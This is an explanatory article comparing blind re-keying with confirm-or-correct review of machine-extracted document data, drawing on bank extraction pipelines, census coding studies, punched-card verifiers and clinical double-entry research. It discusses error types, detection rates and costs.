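# Checking machine-extracted data: blind re-keying compared with confirming pre-filled values

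## What are the two ways of checking machine-extracted data?

Data extraction means reading particular values out of documents, such as a borrower's monthly income or a passport number, and storing each one in its own place in a database. Each value is called a field. Clerks used to do all of this by hand. Software now does much of the reading, but it makes mistakes, so banks and other institutions have people check the results.

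People check machine-extracted data in one of two ways. In blind re-keying, a person enters the value from the document without seeing the machine's answer, and software compares the two entries. In confirm-or-correct review, the person sees the machine's value and either accepts or changes it. Blind re-keying is the older method and dates back to punched-card offices. Statistical agencies call blind re-keying "independent verification" and confirm-or-correct review "dependent verification".

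### One loan file, from scan to decision

In an invented example, a woman applies for a home loan with a payslip, bank statements, a tax form and a scan of her passport. The lender wants about fifty fields from these documents. The payslip gives her employer, gross pay and net pay; the statements give balances and salary deposits; the tax form gives her total income for each of the last two years; and the passport gives her name, date of birth, passport number and expiry date.

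Most of this reaches the lender as images. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OCBC, a bank in Singapore, processes them for its know-your-customer work (the checks a bank must make on who its customers are). Software crops the blank margins, straightens the page and sharpens the contrast. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text, transcribes every page. A search step then ranks the pages by how likely they are to contain a given field, and only the top-ranked pages go to a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as well as words. The model returns the values in a fixed format, with a short remark where one looks ambiguous. The search step matters because the company accounts in OCBC's sample run to 81 pages, and a figure such as net profit may appear on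 only one or two of them. When Han and colleagues skipped the earlier steps and gave the whole document to the same model, the share of correct fields fell from 87% to 55%.

Other systems arrange the steps differently. At the software company Box, Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, convert contracts to text, pick out the passages most relevant to each field, and give the language model only those passages, because sending it page images cost too much. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, also at OCBC, give the page image and a list of fields directly to a vision-language model. All of these systems output a list of field names with a value or a blank beside each.

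That list goes to the reviewer's screen, which shows the document and the fields and may highlight the passage each value came from. The screen may also show a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely the value is to be right, and flag the fields that score low. At OCBC, analysts must confirm or correct every extracted value before anyone bases a decision on it, which Han and colleagues describe as a regulatory requirement. Some institutions also require attestation, a tick or signature to record that the reviewer has checked the field.

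The lender then uses these values to compare her monthly debts with her monthly income and to check her name and date of birth against identity records. Columbia DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage work, includes tasks such as matching payroll deposits to employer records and flagging large deposits for scrutiny. Neither task is much use if the deposit in the database is wrong. Jin and colleagues class a single wrongly approved value, such as a misread account number, as a critical financial and compliance error. They also report that manual checking still accounts for most of the cost of each document at most financial institutions, so lenders have a strong reason to make it cheaper.

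### What the reviewer does under each protocol

Suppose the machine has read the applicant's net pay as 3,412.50. Under blind re-keying, the reviewer sees the payslip and an empty box labelled "net pay". She finds the figure and types it. If her entry matches the machine's, the value is accepted without further review. If the two differ, the field goes to adjudication, where someone, usually a third person, looks at the payslip and decides between them.

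Under confirm-or-correct review, the box already contains 3,412.50, which is called the pre-filled value, or prefill. The reviewer compares it with the payslip and either accepts it or types over it. There is no second entry for software to compare. The database records her acceptance the same way whether she read the payslip closely or didn't look at it.

A wrong value can survive blind re-keying if the second person makes the same mistake as the machine, or if the adjudicator picks the wrong entry. It can survive confirm-or-correct review if the reviewer accepts it, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. However, confirm-or-correct review requires typing only the corrections, while blind re-keying requires typing all fifty fields to find the one or two that are wrong.

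People also make errors when typing, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the machine was wrong. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) had a research assistant and three language models extract 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports. The assistant got 98.4% of fields right, and the best model got 86.0%. Few of the assistant's mistakes came from misunderstanding the medicine. Most were data-entry slips, such as reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but not splitting it across its three boxes.

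Researchers use both designs when they build tests of extraction software. For *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) needed an answer key for 370 business documents. For most of the real documents, they ran several unrelated extraction systems and accepted a value as correct where all of them agreed. Where the systems disagreed because one had made a mistake, a reviewer settled the value by checking the page. For scanned forms, a person accepted, edited or blanked each proposed entry, so the answer key for the forms has whatever weaknesses confirm-or-correct review has.

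### How a value comes out wrong

The simplest error is a misread character. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a tax amount of 2.32 that a model returned as 4.32, and an example in *FinCriticalED* (2025) has 21,829,000 in place of 21,429,000. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists negative amounts that came out positive because they lost the parentheses accountants put around them. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), misread numbers caused 90 of the 260 errors on scanned cognitive tests, the largest share. A reviewer who compares the two strings digit by digit will find an error like this, but without that comparison 21,829,000 looks as plausible as the true figure.

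Sometimes the machine reads the characters correctly but takes them from the wrong place. In an order form in *OCR or Not?* (2026), the correct quantity was 3, but the model gave 12, which was a few rows away in the same column. The same mistake can happen in tables with a column for each year, and one misread heading (2022 for 2023) can put every figure beneath it in the wrong year. Dates are especially prone to this error because a page usually has several. On the bank cheques in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 incorrect ones, largely because it listed everything on the cheque that looked like a date.

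An error is harder to see when the machine reads a value correctly but the value doesn't fit the field's definition. Ji and colleagues give the example of a net total entered as the gross. Jin and colleagues found that a model gave the time a document was printed as its date of issue, with a stated confidence of 94%. OCBC's instructions for the field "dividend" exclude dividends declared but not yet paid, dividends the company received, and dividends per share, any of which might appear a line away from the right figure. Mistakes about units are also of this kind. An Indonesian statement may give its figures in thousands of rupiah, and a model that overlooks the note at the top of the table is out by a factor of a thousand.

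In the loan file, the lender might define monthly income as regular pay without bonuses. If the payslip total includes a one-off bonus, a machine that copies the total has copied it faithfully. A reviewer who checks only that the number appears on the payslip will accept it, and a second keyer who does not know the rule will type the same number and produce a match. Errors of this sort are common. On one collection of real invoices, Jin and colleagues could find 85% of a model's values on the page, yet only 52% were correct, so at least a third of the values were there in print and still wrong for their field. (The marking was strict, and an address with a word missing counted as an error.)

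A machine can also invent a value. Ji and colleagues give an example of an address that appears nowhere in the document, and Zhang and colleagues report that the typical failure on dense forms is filling in blank fields. Invented numbers made up 36 of the 260 errors on the cognitive tests.

The reverse is omission, where the document contains the value and the machine returns a blank. Omissions are most common in long lists. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88% on documents of up to ten pages and 28% on those over fifty, mainly because it stopped before the end and dropped whole records. A reviewer sees the same empty box whether the machine missed a value or the document has none, so she has to search the document for something that may not be there.

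### How accurate are current systems?

Published accuracy figures vary widely depending on the document. Han and colleagues tested OCBC's system, which used a small model that the bank could run itself, on 120 of the bank's own files. It got 87.3% of fields right overall, 96.9% on payslips and 84.0% on financial statements. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial products on finance documents in mid-2026, and the best scores were 96.3% for LlamaExtract Agentic Plus and 96.2% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Their score combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of expected values that the system returned. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, but Codex's nearly equal score makes the general level of accuracy believable.

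Models score lower on tasks that need more interpretation. In Vals AI's *MortgageTax*, a model must extract the tax year, county and parcel number from images of tax certificates and calculate the annual amount due. The leading model in September 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 72%. The rules depend on definitions like those just described. For instance, if a certificate covers 2023–2024, only 2023 counts as correct.

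These figures are mostly per field, but a lender cares at least as much about whether the whole file is correct. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct file is the per-field accuracy raised to the power of the number of fields. With 50 fields at 99% accuracy each, that is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so roughly 40% of files contain at least one error.

Real data follow this arithmetic in some cases but not in others. Goh and Mueller (2026) measured accuracy per field and per document in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. When GPT-5 extracted seven fields from financial news and filings, it got 94.9% of fields right and 70.0% of documents entirely right, close to the 69% expected if errors were independent. In a second set, with 56 fields of personal information and 97.9% accuracy per field, 46% of documents had no errors, compared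 with about 30% expected under independence. The errors in that set must have been concentrated in fewer documents.

### Counting what a check catches

To illustrate the measures, an invented bank processes 1,000 loan files a day with 50 fields in each, and the machine gets 1% of fields wrong. That makes 500 wrong values among 50,000. The 1% is a round number, lower than the error rates in the finance figures above. At OCBC's accuracy on payslips, the bank would have about 1,500 wrong values a day. At the 1% rate, if errors are independent, about 605 files have no wrong values, about 306 have one, and about 90 have two or more.

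Any check of a value can end in four ways. The table shows them for the invented bank, also assuming that its reviewers catch 80% of wrong values and wrongly change one in every thousand right values.

| | Reviewer leaves the value | Reviewer changes the value |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's value is right** (49,500) | Correct acceptance: about 49,450 | False correction: about 50 |
| **Machine's value is wrong** (500) | Miss: 100 | Detection: 400 |

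The detection rate is the share of wrong values that the check catches, here 400 out of 500. A miss is a wrong value accepted, and a false correction is a right value changed to a wrong one. The same table works for blind re-keying if "changes" refers to the value that stands after adjudication. If the reviewer notices a wrong value but replaces it with a different wrong value, that counts as a detection but leaves the file wrong, so a careful study reports these cases separately.

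In this example 150 wrong values reach the credit decision, and the check created a third of them. Even a small rate of false corrections adds this many errors because right values outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

The detection rate also distinguishes reviewers whose overall accuracy is nearly the same. After this review, 99.7% of the bank's values are correct. If the reviewers had accepted every value without opening any documents, 99% would have been correct.

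## Where did blind re-keying come from?

Blind re-keying began in offices that stored their data on punched cards. An operator read an order form or a bank slip and typed its contents on a keypunch, which cut holes in a card. The holes in each of the card's 80 columns stood for one character. The finished card did not show whether she had typed the right digit, so offices that needed to avoid mistakes had a second operator type the same documents again.

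### The card verifier

IBM made a machine for this second typing, the 056 Card Verifier, which the IT History Society dates to 1949 (*IBM 056 Card Verifier*). It looked much like a keypunch but had pins that detected holes instead of punches that made them. The second operator loaded the punched cards and retyped everything from the original documents. At each column the machine compared her keystroke with the holes. If they matched, the card moved on; otherwise it stopped and a red light came on.

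After a mismatch, the operator reset the machine and tried again. She had three tries in all, and if the third also disagreed, the verifier cut a notch in the top edge of the card above that column. A card that passed got a notch on its right edge. IBM's *Card Verifier Type 56* (1952), a manual for repair engineers, describes how the circuit for the right-edge notch starts after column 80 and skips any card with an error. Someone later punched a fresh copy of each faulty card, and the verifier operator checked the copy.

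*The IBM 026 Key Punch*, a Columbia University Computing History page, explains that offices had one person punch the data and another re-key it to reduce systematic errors. Someone who reads a clerk's handwritten 7 as a 1 will probably misread it again an hour later. Banks and the military bought verifiers, the machines used for re-keying, but Columbia apparently never had one.

Blind re-keying works because two people rarely make the same mistake. If each operator mistypes one digit in 100 at random, both get a given digit wrong once in 10,000 times, and both type the same wrong digit about once in 90,000, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. But misreadings aren't random. Both operators can misread a smudged digit the same way, and then the card passes with the error.

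Offices today compare two finished entries and send any disagreement to an adjudicator, whereas the operator of a punched-card verifier learned of each mismatch as she typed and settled it herself. She could not rely on seeing what the first operator had typed, but she knew when her keystroke differed from it. Some operators learned to guess the wrong character and type it, which let the error through, and some offices altered their machines to allow fewer tries. The machine also stopped on cards that had been punched with the right characters. In its *24 26 Operators Guide*, IBM blamed false error lights on warped cards, badly aligned holes, and operators who struck the shift key and a character key at the same moment.

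### What the second typing cost

By 1969 IBM was telling its sales staff that some customers could do without key verification, in which every character is typed a second time. Its confidential *Data Entry Marketing Guide* described this as the most complete way to check input, but also as potentially much more expensive than proofing, in which a person reads the entered data against the source. Some customers had already switched to proofing and saved a good deal, because people read faster than they type.

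In one of the handbook's examples, a company that processed 70,000 invoices a week had 17 keypunches and 12 verifiers, with one operator at each. The total cost was $15,313, including $13,050 in wages. The verifiers and their operators accounted for $6,096, or about 40%. IBM estimated that operators noticed about five in six of their own keying errors as they made them, so the company was spending that 40% to find the remaining sixth.

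IBM recommended proofreading when the data were mostly letters and an error would do no serious harm. It advised the proofreader to work from a printout of what the computer had stored, which is confirm-or-correct review done on paper instead of a screen. Loan files don't fit IBM's conditions well, because many of their important fields are numbers, and a wrong number can change the lending decision.

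Computers offered another way to save on typing. If a clerk enters a quantity, a unit price and an amount, a program can multiply the first two and compare the result with the third. A customer number can carry a check digit, calculated from the other digits, so that most typing errors produce an invalid number. In the invoice example, IBM proposed to replace most of the keypunches with display screens connected to the computer, and to stop typing these four fields and the invoice number a second time. With other savings in keying, this would reduce the number of operators needed from 29 to 22. The total bill would fall only to $14,809, because the screens and computer time cost more than the old machines.

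The argument that blind re-keying costs too much is therefore more than half a century old. IBM recommended proofing but gave no estimate of how many errors a proofreader would miss, although government statisticians were already measuring this.

### Independent and dependent verification

Statistical agencies had a harder task than copying, called coding. On a census form, people describe their jobs in their own words, and a clerk must find the matching number in a long list of occupations. Clerks do the same for the cause of death on a death certificate. According to Lyberg's *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (1986), coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years, and about 13.5% of the occupation codes were still wrong after checking.

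Agencies checked codes either by dependent verification, their version of confirm-or-correct review, or by independent verification, their version of blind re-keying. Independent verification could involve more than one extra coder, and agencies then chose the final code by a rule such as a majority vote.

Sweden had taken dependent verification for granted, and the designers of the checks for its 1965 census proposed no alternative. Sweden then received evaluation results from the US Census Bureau, which had used three independent coders in its 1960 census, and in 1967 the Swedes ran their own study. Statistics Sweden later adopted the rule of thumb that a dependent verifier leaves half of the wrong codes unchanged. Lyberg also credits the statistician George Minton, who in 1972 analysed how inspectors' own errors upset the sampling plans that agencies relied on.

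Some American figures were worse. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (1984) describes the practice of the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the US agency that codes causes of death. It reports that studies there and at the Census Bureau found dependent verifiers biased towards the first coder's work. In some cases they accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, and they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. At that rate, the invented bank's reviewers would let through 350 of their 500 wrong values a day and make hardly any false corrections. But 70% was the worst case, and it comes from a task that demands more judgement than most fields in a loan file.

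For simple items, the same studies favoured dependent verification, the cheaper method. Harris concluded that it was more effective for items such as sex, age and place of birth, while independent verification was much more accurate for medical coding. He gave no figures for the simple items, so the size of the advantage is unclear. A likely reason for it is that a wrong entry for sex is obvious to anyone who looks, while a second coder adds errors of her own that someone must resolve.

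Loan files contain some fields that need judgement and others that only need copying. Working out monthly income without a one-off bonus takes judgement, and Harris's evidence suggests a lender would do better to have a second person work it out blind. A passport number only needs copying, but its nine characters are harder to compare by eye than a single letter for sex. Harris's evidence doesn't show whether blind re-keying or confirmation suits it better.

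Convenience mattered as well as accuracy. On paper forms, an agency had to mask the first code, photocopy the form or have coders write on separate sheets to keep the second coder from seeing it. Lyberg found masking clumsy and copying expensive. Computers removed much of this trouble. *An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area*, by Cevis and Peregoy, described both arrangements in use at the Census Bureau in 1984. When clerks looked up industry codes in printed manuals, an inspector checked the codes they had written. When clerks worked at terminals, someone else redid a sample of the work with the same programs, and the computer matched the two sets of records overnight.

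The Bureau's methods staff also wanted inspectors to be independent of the production units, or at least to be the most experienced people available, but managers often ignored this. The data entry units rotated their keyers through inspection, partly because keyers could earn bonuses for fast production and inspectors could not.

Lyberg thought agencies should assign their best people to coding rather than checking. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 10% of cases and another in 20%, and that a dependent verifier misses half of the errors made by either group. Usually the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, which leaves 20% × 50% = 10% of cases wrong. If the groups swap, 10% × 50% = 5% are wrong. Managers resisted the idea, but the evaluations Lyberg had seen suggested that the share of errors verifiers caught was fairly stable whoever did the checking. If that also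 holds when people check software's output, a bank whose reviewers miss half the errors will reduce errors more by halving the machine's error rate than by modestly improving its reviewers.

### How missed errors let a bad batch through

NCHS checked only a sample of each coder's work and used it to decide whether to accept the whole batch or have someone code it again. If a verifier missed errors, the wrong codes in the sample stayed in the data and the whole batch looked more accurate than it was.

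Harris illustrated this with a plan in which the verifier checks 90 codes and accepts the batch if she finds seven or fewer errors. If 14% of the codes are wrong, the sample contains 12.6 errors on average. A verifier who catches them all will usually reject the batch, but one who misses half will find 6.3 on average, which is under the limit.

The exact probabilities come from the binomial formula. If p is the batch's true error rate and m is the share of errors the verifier misses, she records an error on each code with probability q = p(1 − m). The chance that she accepts the batch is the sum, for k from 0 to 7, of C(90, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(90 − k), where C(90, k) is the number of ways to choose k codes out of 90. The table gives the results for three error rates.

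| True error rate in the batch | Chance of acceptance if the verifier misses nothing | Chance of acceptance if she misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
| 14% | 5% | 71% |

The figures in the last row match the .053 and .706 that Harris reported. At error rates up to about 4%, the two verifiers make nearly the same decisions because both accept almost everything. Their decisions differ when the coding is very poor, which is when the agency most needs the check to work.

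### From three coders to two

For its medical coding, NCHS used three-way independent verification. A production coder coded the whole batch, two other coders separately coded the same sample from it, and a computer compared the three sets of codes. Any code that at least two coders chose counted as correct. If the production coder's error rate was too high, the entire batch had to be coded and checked again.

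This was expensive, so the agency looked for savings. It first tried sequential sampling, in which checking stops once there is enough evidence to accept or reject a batch. A hospital survey needed 250 codes from each of two sample coders, and in theory sequential sampling would cut that total of 500 to an average of 61. But the verifier had to know the running count of errors, which in practice required dependent verification, so the agency needed another method.

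In 1982 it moved its three main medical coding operations to two coders, with a third person settling disagreements. The US and Swedish censuses of 1970 had already used this arrangement. A third coder is needed only when the first two disagree, because if they agree, a third can't change the majority.

An earlier study of death certificates by Harris and D. K. French had shown how often the third coder would be needed. All three coders chose the same code in 90.3% of cases, and nearly all the others were two-to-one splits. If one coder is removed, the remaining two still agree in every unanimous case, but they agree in only a third of the two-to-one splits, when the removed coder was the odd one out. Two coders would therefore agree on more than 93% of codes, leaving about 6.7% for the adjudicator.

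The two-coder system was hardly less accurate than taking the majority of three coders. In the same study, a unanimous code was correct 98.5% of the time, and a code chosen by two of the three coders was correct slightly less than 80% of the time. The majority code was right in about 97% of cases. For the two-coder system, Harris assumed that the adjudicator would also be right 80% of the time. Out of 100 codes, the two coders would then agree on about 93, of which about 91 would be correct, and the adjudicator would get between five and six of the remaining seven right, again giving a total of about 97.

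Neither system could have caught an error when all three coders had independently made the same one, because their entries matched. If 1.5% of unanimous codes were wrong, these errors affected more than one code in every 100. About three codes in 100 were wrong altogether, so roughly two-fifths of the remaining errors were unanimous.

It's also hard to know what "correct" means in this work. Harris found that 98% of the medical descriptions led to a single right code, but the rest did not. Evaluators in Sweden treated expert coders' choices as the truth, but when Lyberg and others had those experts code the same census records twice, the experts changed their answers often enough that Lyberg found it disturbing.

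When NCHS switched to two coders and smaller samples, it spent 75% less staff time each year on measuring the quality of its medical coding. The smaller samples also made it more likely that a bad batch would pass. For death certificates, one plan sampled 900 codes and its replacement sampled 90. A batch with 10% errors had virtually no chance of passing under the old plan and a 30% chance under the new one. Harris accepted this because the average error rate had been between 2.8% and 3.0% from 1980 to 1982, so a batch that bad would be unusual.

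### Could dependent verification be improved?

Independent verification, even with two coders, means redoing the checked work from the beginning. For that reason, many agencies never adopted it or used it only on samples, and dependent verification remained common.

Nearly three decades after Harris, Lars Lyberg returned to the problem with three co-authors in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012), which reported experiments on two kinds of survey work. In coding, verifiers who could see the first answer missed at least half of the errors, roughly in line with the Swedish rule of thumb. In the other task, people checked a list of the homes in an area and added 81% of those that were missing. The share of errors that dependent verification misses therefore varies with the task, from about a fifth in this case to the 70% that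 Harris had reported for some coding.

The usual remedy was to switch to independent verification, which finds more of the errors. Lyberg and colleagues pointed out that it costs more, is harder to organise and introduces errors of its own. They asked whether agencies could instead keep the cheaper method and redesign it, using psychological research on how people check an answer they have already seen, so that verifiers would catch more errors.

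## How many errors does each method catch when people do the first entry?

The statistical agencies mostly studied coding, where clerks have to use judgement. For plain copying, the best measurements come from medical research and psychology, where staff type paper forms into a database. Researchers there call blind re-keying "double data entry" or "double entry". They have compared it with visual checking, in which someone compares the form with the entered values by eye, and with reading aloud, in which one person reads out one version while a second person follows along in the other. Both are kinds of confirm-or-correct review, because the checker works from the first entry.

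### Typing again, or bringing in a fresh person

Data managers in Japan often check entries by reading them aloud, either instead of double entry or in addition to it. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, tested the two methods at a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Each of 560 forms was randomly assigned to one of two operators, who typed it once. The operators made errors in 358 of the 104,720 fields (0.34%). The forms then went through both kinds of check, each in two versions, one by the operator who had typed the form and one by the other operator.

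| Share of the 358 errors caught | Different operator | Same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 88.3% (316 errors) | 69.0% (247 errors) |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% (213 errors) | 39.9% (143 errors) |

Double entry caught about 29 percentage points more errors than reading aloud, whether the same operator or a different one did the checking. With either method, a different operator caught 19 or 20 points more than the same one, probably because people often repeat their own misreadings. Much of the benefit that offices credit to typing everything twice therefore comes from the second person. An office where the same clerk types each form twice would catch 69.0% of errors, less than ten points more than if a colleague only listened and compared.

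A reviewer checking a machine's output did not make the first entry, so the "different operator" column is the closer guide for a bank. At those rates, the invented bank with 500 wrong values a day would miss about 60 with blind re-keying and about 200 with a check like reading aloud. These figures are rough, because typists and machines make different kinds of errors.

The study had only two operators, so it can't show how much people differ. Its total of 358 errors leaves out any that every check missed, so the true detection rates are a little lower than the table shows.

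### The laboratory experiments

Kimberly Barchard, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has run a series of experiments on students. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking, or single entry without a check. Each student typed 30 data sheets. The visual checkers left about thirty times as many errors as the students who used double entry (2,958% more), and did not do significantly better than those who typed the sheets once without checking.

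Checking by eye did much worse here than expected from the Japanese figures, perhaps partly because the students were checking their own typing. In the later experiments, the researchers typed the sheets themselves and put in errors on purpose, so every checker was new to the data.

In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues gave 38 students 680 values each to check. Double entry left an average of 0.47 errors per student, reading aloud with a partner left 1.14, and visual checking left 12.42. Only seven students read aloud, too few to show a reliable difference between reading aloud and double entry.

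The next two experiments found smaller gaps. *Improving data accuracy* (Barchard and Verenikina, 2013) compared the same three methods, and double entry was again the most accurate. According to *Double Entry*, by Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, students who used the other two methods left 20% more errors than those who used double entry. Maxim and colleagues then tested 101 students on the three methods and a fourth, solo reading aloud, in which one person reads the paper form out loud and compares it with the screen. Compared with double entry, solo reading left twice as many errors, visual checking 2.4 times as many, and reading with a partner 4.7 times as many.

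The results for visual checking therefore run from 1.2 times as many errors as double entry to about thirty times. The range is wide partly because double entry leaves so few errors. When it leaves half an error per student, one more per student would more than double the denominator of the ratio. The ratios also compare only the errors left at the end, so they can't be converted into detection rates without knowing how many errors there were at the start. They are good evidence that double entry is the most accurate method, since it left the fewest errors in every one of these experiments, but weak evidence of how much better it is. Kawado's percentages are more useful for judging the size of the difference.

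*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of the experiments, with 412 students. Double entry was again far more accurate than the other methods. But whenever students using it left an error in the data, they had made the two entries match, and sometimes they did this by adding a new error. Suppose the form and the first entry both have 47, and the student types 74. The software highlights the mismatch. If she changes the 47 to 74, the highlight disappears and the file now holds a wrong value.

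This is a false correction, and it happens because the student is trying to clear the mismatch and has stopped looking at the form. Some operators of IBM's card verifier similarly guessed at the wrong character to get the card through. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person correct the mismatches, as the adjudicator does in the agencies' systems. The students in Barchard's experiments settled their own mismatches, so the results probably understate how well double entry works with an adjudicator.

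### Which method is slower?

Most studies found double entry slower than other checking methods. At the kidney registry it took 74.8 hours, 29% more than the 57.9 hours for reading aloud. In the experiment by Maxim and colleagues it took 34% longer than solo reading, 45% longer than visual checking and 60% longer than reading with a partner.

One conflicting result can be set aside. Kawamoto and others reported in 2014 that double entry was the fastest of the four methods, but Maxim and colleagues point out that only one participant in that study used double entry, and the differences in average time were not significant.

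Partner reading occupies two people, though, so the comparison should count both people's time. If a partner session takes 100 minutes, it uses 200 minutes of staff time, while one person doing double entry would finish in 160. Double entry therefore takes longer but costs less in wages. This doesn't necessarily hold for the Japanese registry, where speech-synthesis software did the reading, according to Johnson and colleagues.

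The students' times may also exaggerate the gap for trained staff. About 59% of the students in the experiment by Maxim and colleagues had no laboratory experience, and professional keyers type faster. The students also worked from one-page sheets on which every value had a fixed place. In a long set of company accounts, a reviewer may spend most of her time finding the figure, which she has to do under either method to check it properly, so typing it would add little time. Accepting the pre-filled value without looking for the figure saves far more time, but only because it skips the check.

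### Two blind transcriptions, or one and a review

Barchard's students worked without an adjudicator. *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) compared two methods at FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation whose volunteers copy names and dates from old records into a searchable index. One method was double entry plus adjudication, and the other was a second person's review of a single transcription. Review took less time but was less accurate for some fields.

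This is the closest test of the two protocols between human workers, and its result agrees with Kawado's figures. FamilySearch itself moved towards review, announcing in 2016 that it would open reviewing to every volunteer who had indexed enough records. According to The Family History Guide's *New at FamilySearch*, FamilySearch has since ended indexing by people and now asks volunteers to check names read by a computer and suggest corrections. The shift shows how much an organisation with a large backlog values its volunteers' time, but it isn't evidence that review is as accurate.

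One experiment did find that people do better when they can see an earlier answer. Zooniverse is a website where volunteers help with research, usually by judging each item independently. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues tried an alternative in 2018 on the letters of American anti-slavery campaigners, reported in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*. One group of volunteers transcribed each line without seeing anyone else's version. The other group could open earlier transcriptions and choose one to fill the text box, then submit or edit it. In both groups, software combined the versions of each line by a word-by-word vote.

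An expert transcribed five of the letters, 19 pages in all, for comparison. The group that could see earlier work came closer to the expert's text on 14 pages, the independent group came closer on four, and the two groups tied on one. The difference was statistically significant.

Two features of the study weaken this result. On the three pages with the biggest gaps, the software that combined the independent group's work had wrongly merged neighbouring lines, which caused some of that group's errors. Anyone who hadn't logged in also went to the independent group, so it may have had more casual volunteers. The result is still plausible for 1830s letters, where the hard part is working out what a word is and someone else's reading can help. A printed payslip is easy to read, and the danger there is a mistake that nobody notices. If a lender's documents include handwriting, the Zooniverse result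 may be relevant to the handwritten fields.

### Error rates in finished databases

Experiments measure the share of errors that a check catches, but the methods can also be compared by the number of errors left in databases built with each. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) gathered 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, dropped outliers and combined the results.

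| Method | Pooled error rate | Range, in errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 2 to 358 |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 4 to 650 |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 4 to 33 |

In abstraction, someone reads a patient's notes and decides what to record. The other three methods start from a structured form. Optical scanning did worse than a single typist, but the latest paper is from 2008, so none covers current software.

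According to these figures, double entry halves the errors that single entry leaves. Kawado's figures imply a much larger benefit. If an operator gets 0.34% of fields wrong and a different operator catches 88.3% of those errors by re-keying, about 0.04% of fields remain wrong.

The pooled rates differ from this partly because they compare different databases. A team that pays for double entry may also be more careful in other ways, which would make double entry look better than it is, or it may choose double entry because its forms are hard to read, which would make it look worse. Only eight of the papers reported controlled comparisons. Most of the rest gave the error rate of a single study in passing.

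Teams also count errors differently. Some may allow a date that is two days off, while others count it as an error. Some include blank fields in the total number of fields, which lowers the error rate. Garza and colleagues report that such choices can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Some teams also compared the database with the original medical record instead of the form, which adds errors made before data entry. Double entry can't remove those errors, so including them makes its advantage look smaller.

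Teams with high error rates are probably also less likely to publish them. Garza and colleagues think these biases together lower the reported rates and narrow the differences between methods. If so, the pooled figures understate the benefit of double entry. They give a reasonable estimate of an ordinary typist's accuracy but a poor one of how many errors a second typist catches.

*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) avoids the problem of comparing different databases by testing each method on the same forms, which were questionnaires from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients. In 21,608 check-box fields, single entry left eight errors and double entry left one, a reduction of 87.5%, close to Kawado's 88.3%. A scanner that detected ticks also left one. In 297 handwritten number fields, single entry left two errors,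 double entry one and the scanner three, too few to tell the methods apart. Paulsen and colleagues counted a value as correct if all the methods agreed on it, so they would have missed any error the methods shared.

### Errors that a second typing can't reach

Suppose a trial form asks for a patient's resting blood pressure. The notes give 150 on arrival and 135 after a rest, and the nurse filling in the form writes 150. Two operators then type 150 from the form, the entries match, and the wrong value goes into the database. Double entry compares two typed copies of the form, so it can't find a mistake already on the form.

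In clinical research, most errors come from abstraction. At the pooled rates, abstraction puts about 657 errors into every 10,000 fields. Typing the forms once adds about 29 more, while double entry adds about 14 instead. Double entry therefore reduces the total by only 2%, from about 686 to about 671. Adding rates from different studies is crude, but the conclusion would hold even if any of them changed a lot.

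A reviewer who re-keys a loan file works from the payslip itself, so she repeats the reading and interpretation as well as the typing. If the machine has entered gross pay as net pay, she will probably enter the right figure and the software will find a mismatch. Her work is closer to the agencies' independent coding of causes of death than to double entry in a trial. She still can't catch an error the employer made on the payslip, or one that comes from a rule neither she nor the machine applies.

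### Is double entry worth its cost?

Clinical researchers have debated the value of double data entry for decades. In a 1998 paper, *Double data entry: what value, what price?*, Day, Fayers and Harvey argued that not every trial needs it. Two years later, King and Lashley published *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry*.

The objection is understandable given the figures above. At the kidney registry, the second operator had to retype about 330 fields for each error she caught. In the Danish questionnaires, removing seven errors by double entry required retyping 21,608 fields, or more than 3,000 for each error. Checks that take less work can find the most damaging mistakes. For example, a program can reject a body weight of 700 kg. The remaining errors are mostly small, and small random errors tend to cancel out in an average over hundreds of patients.

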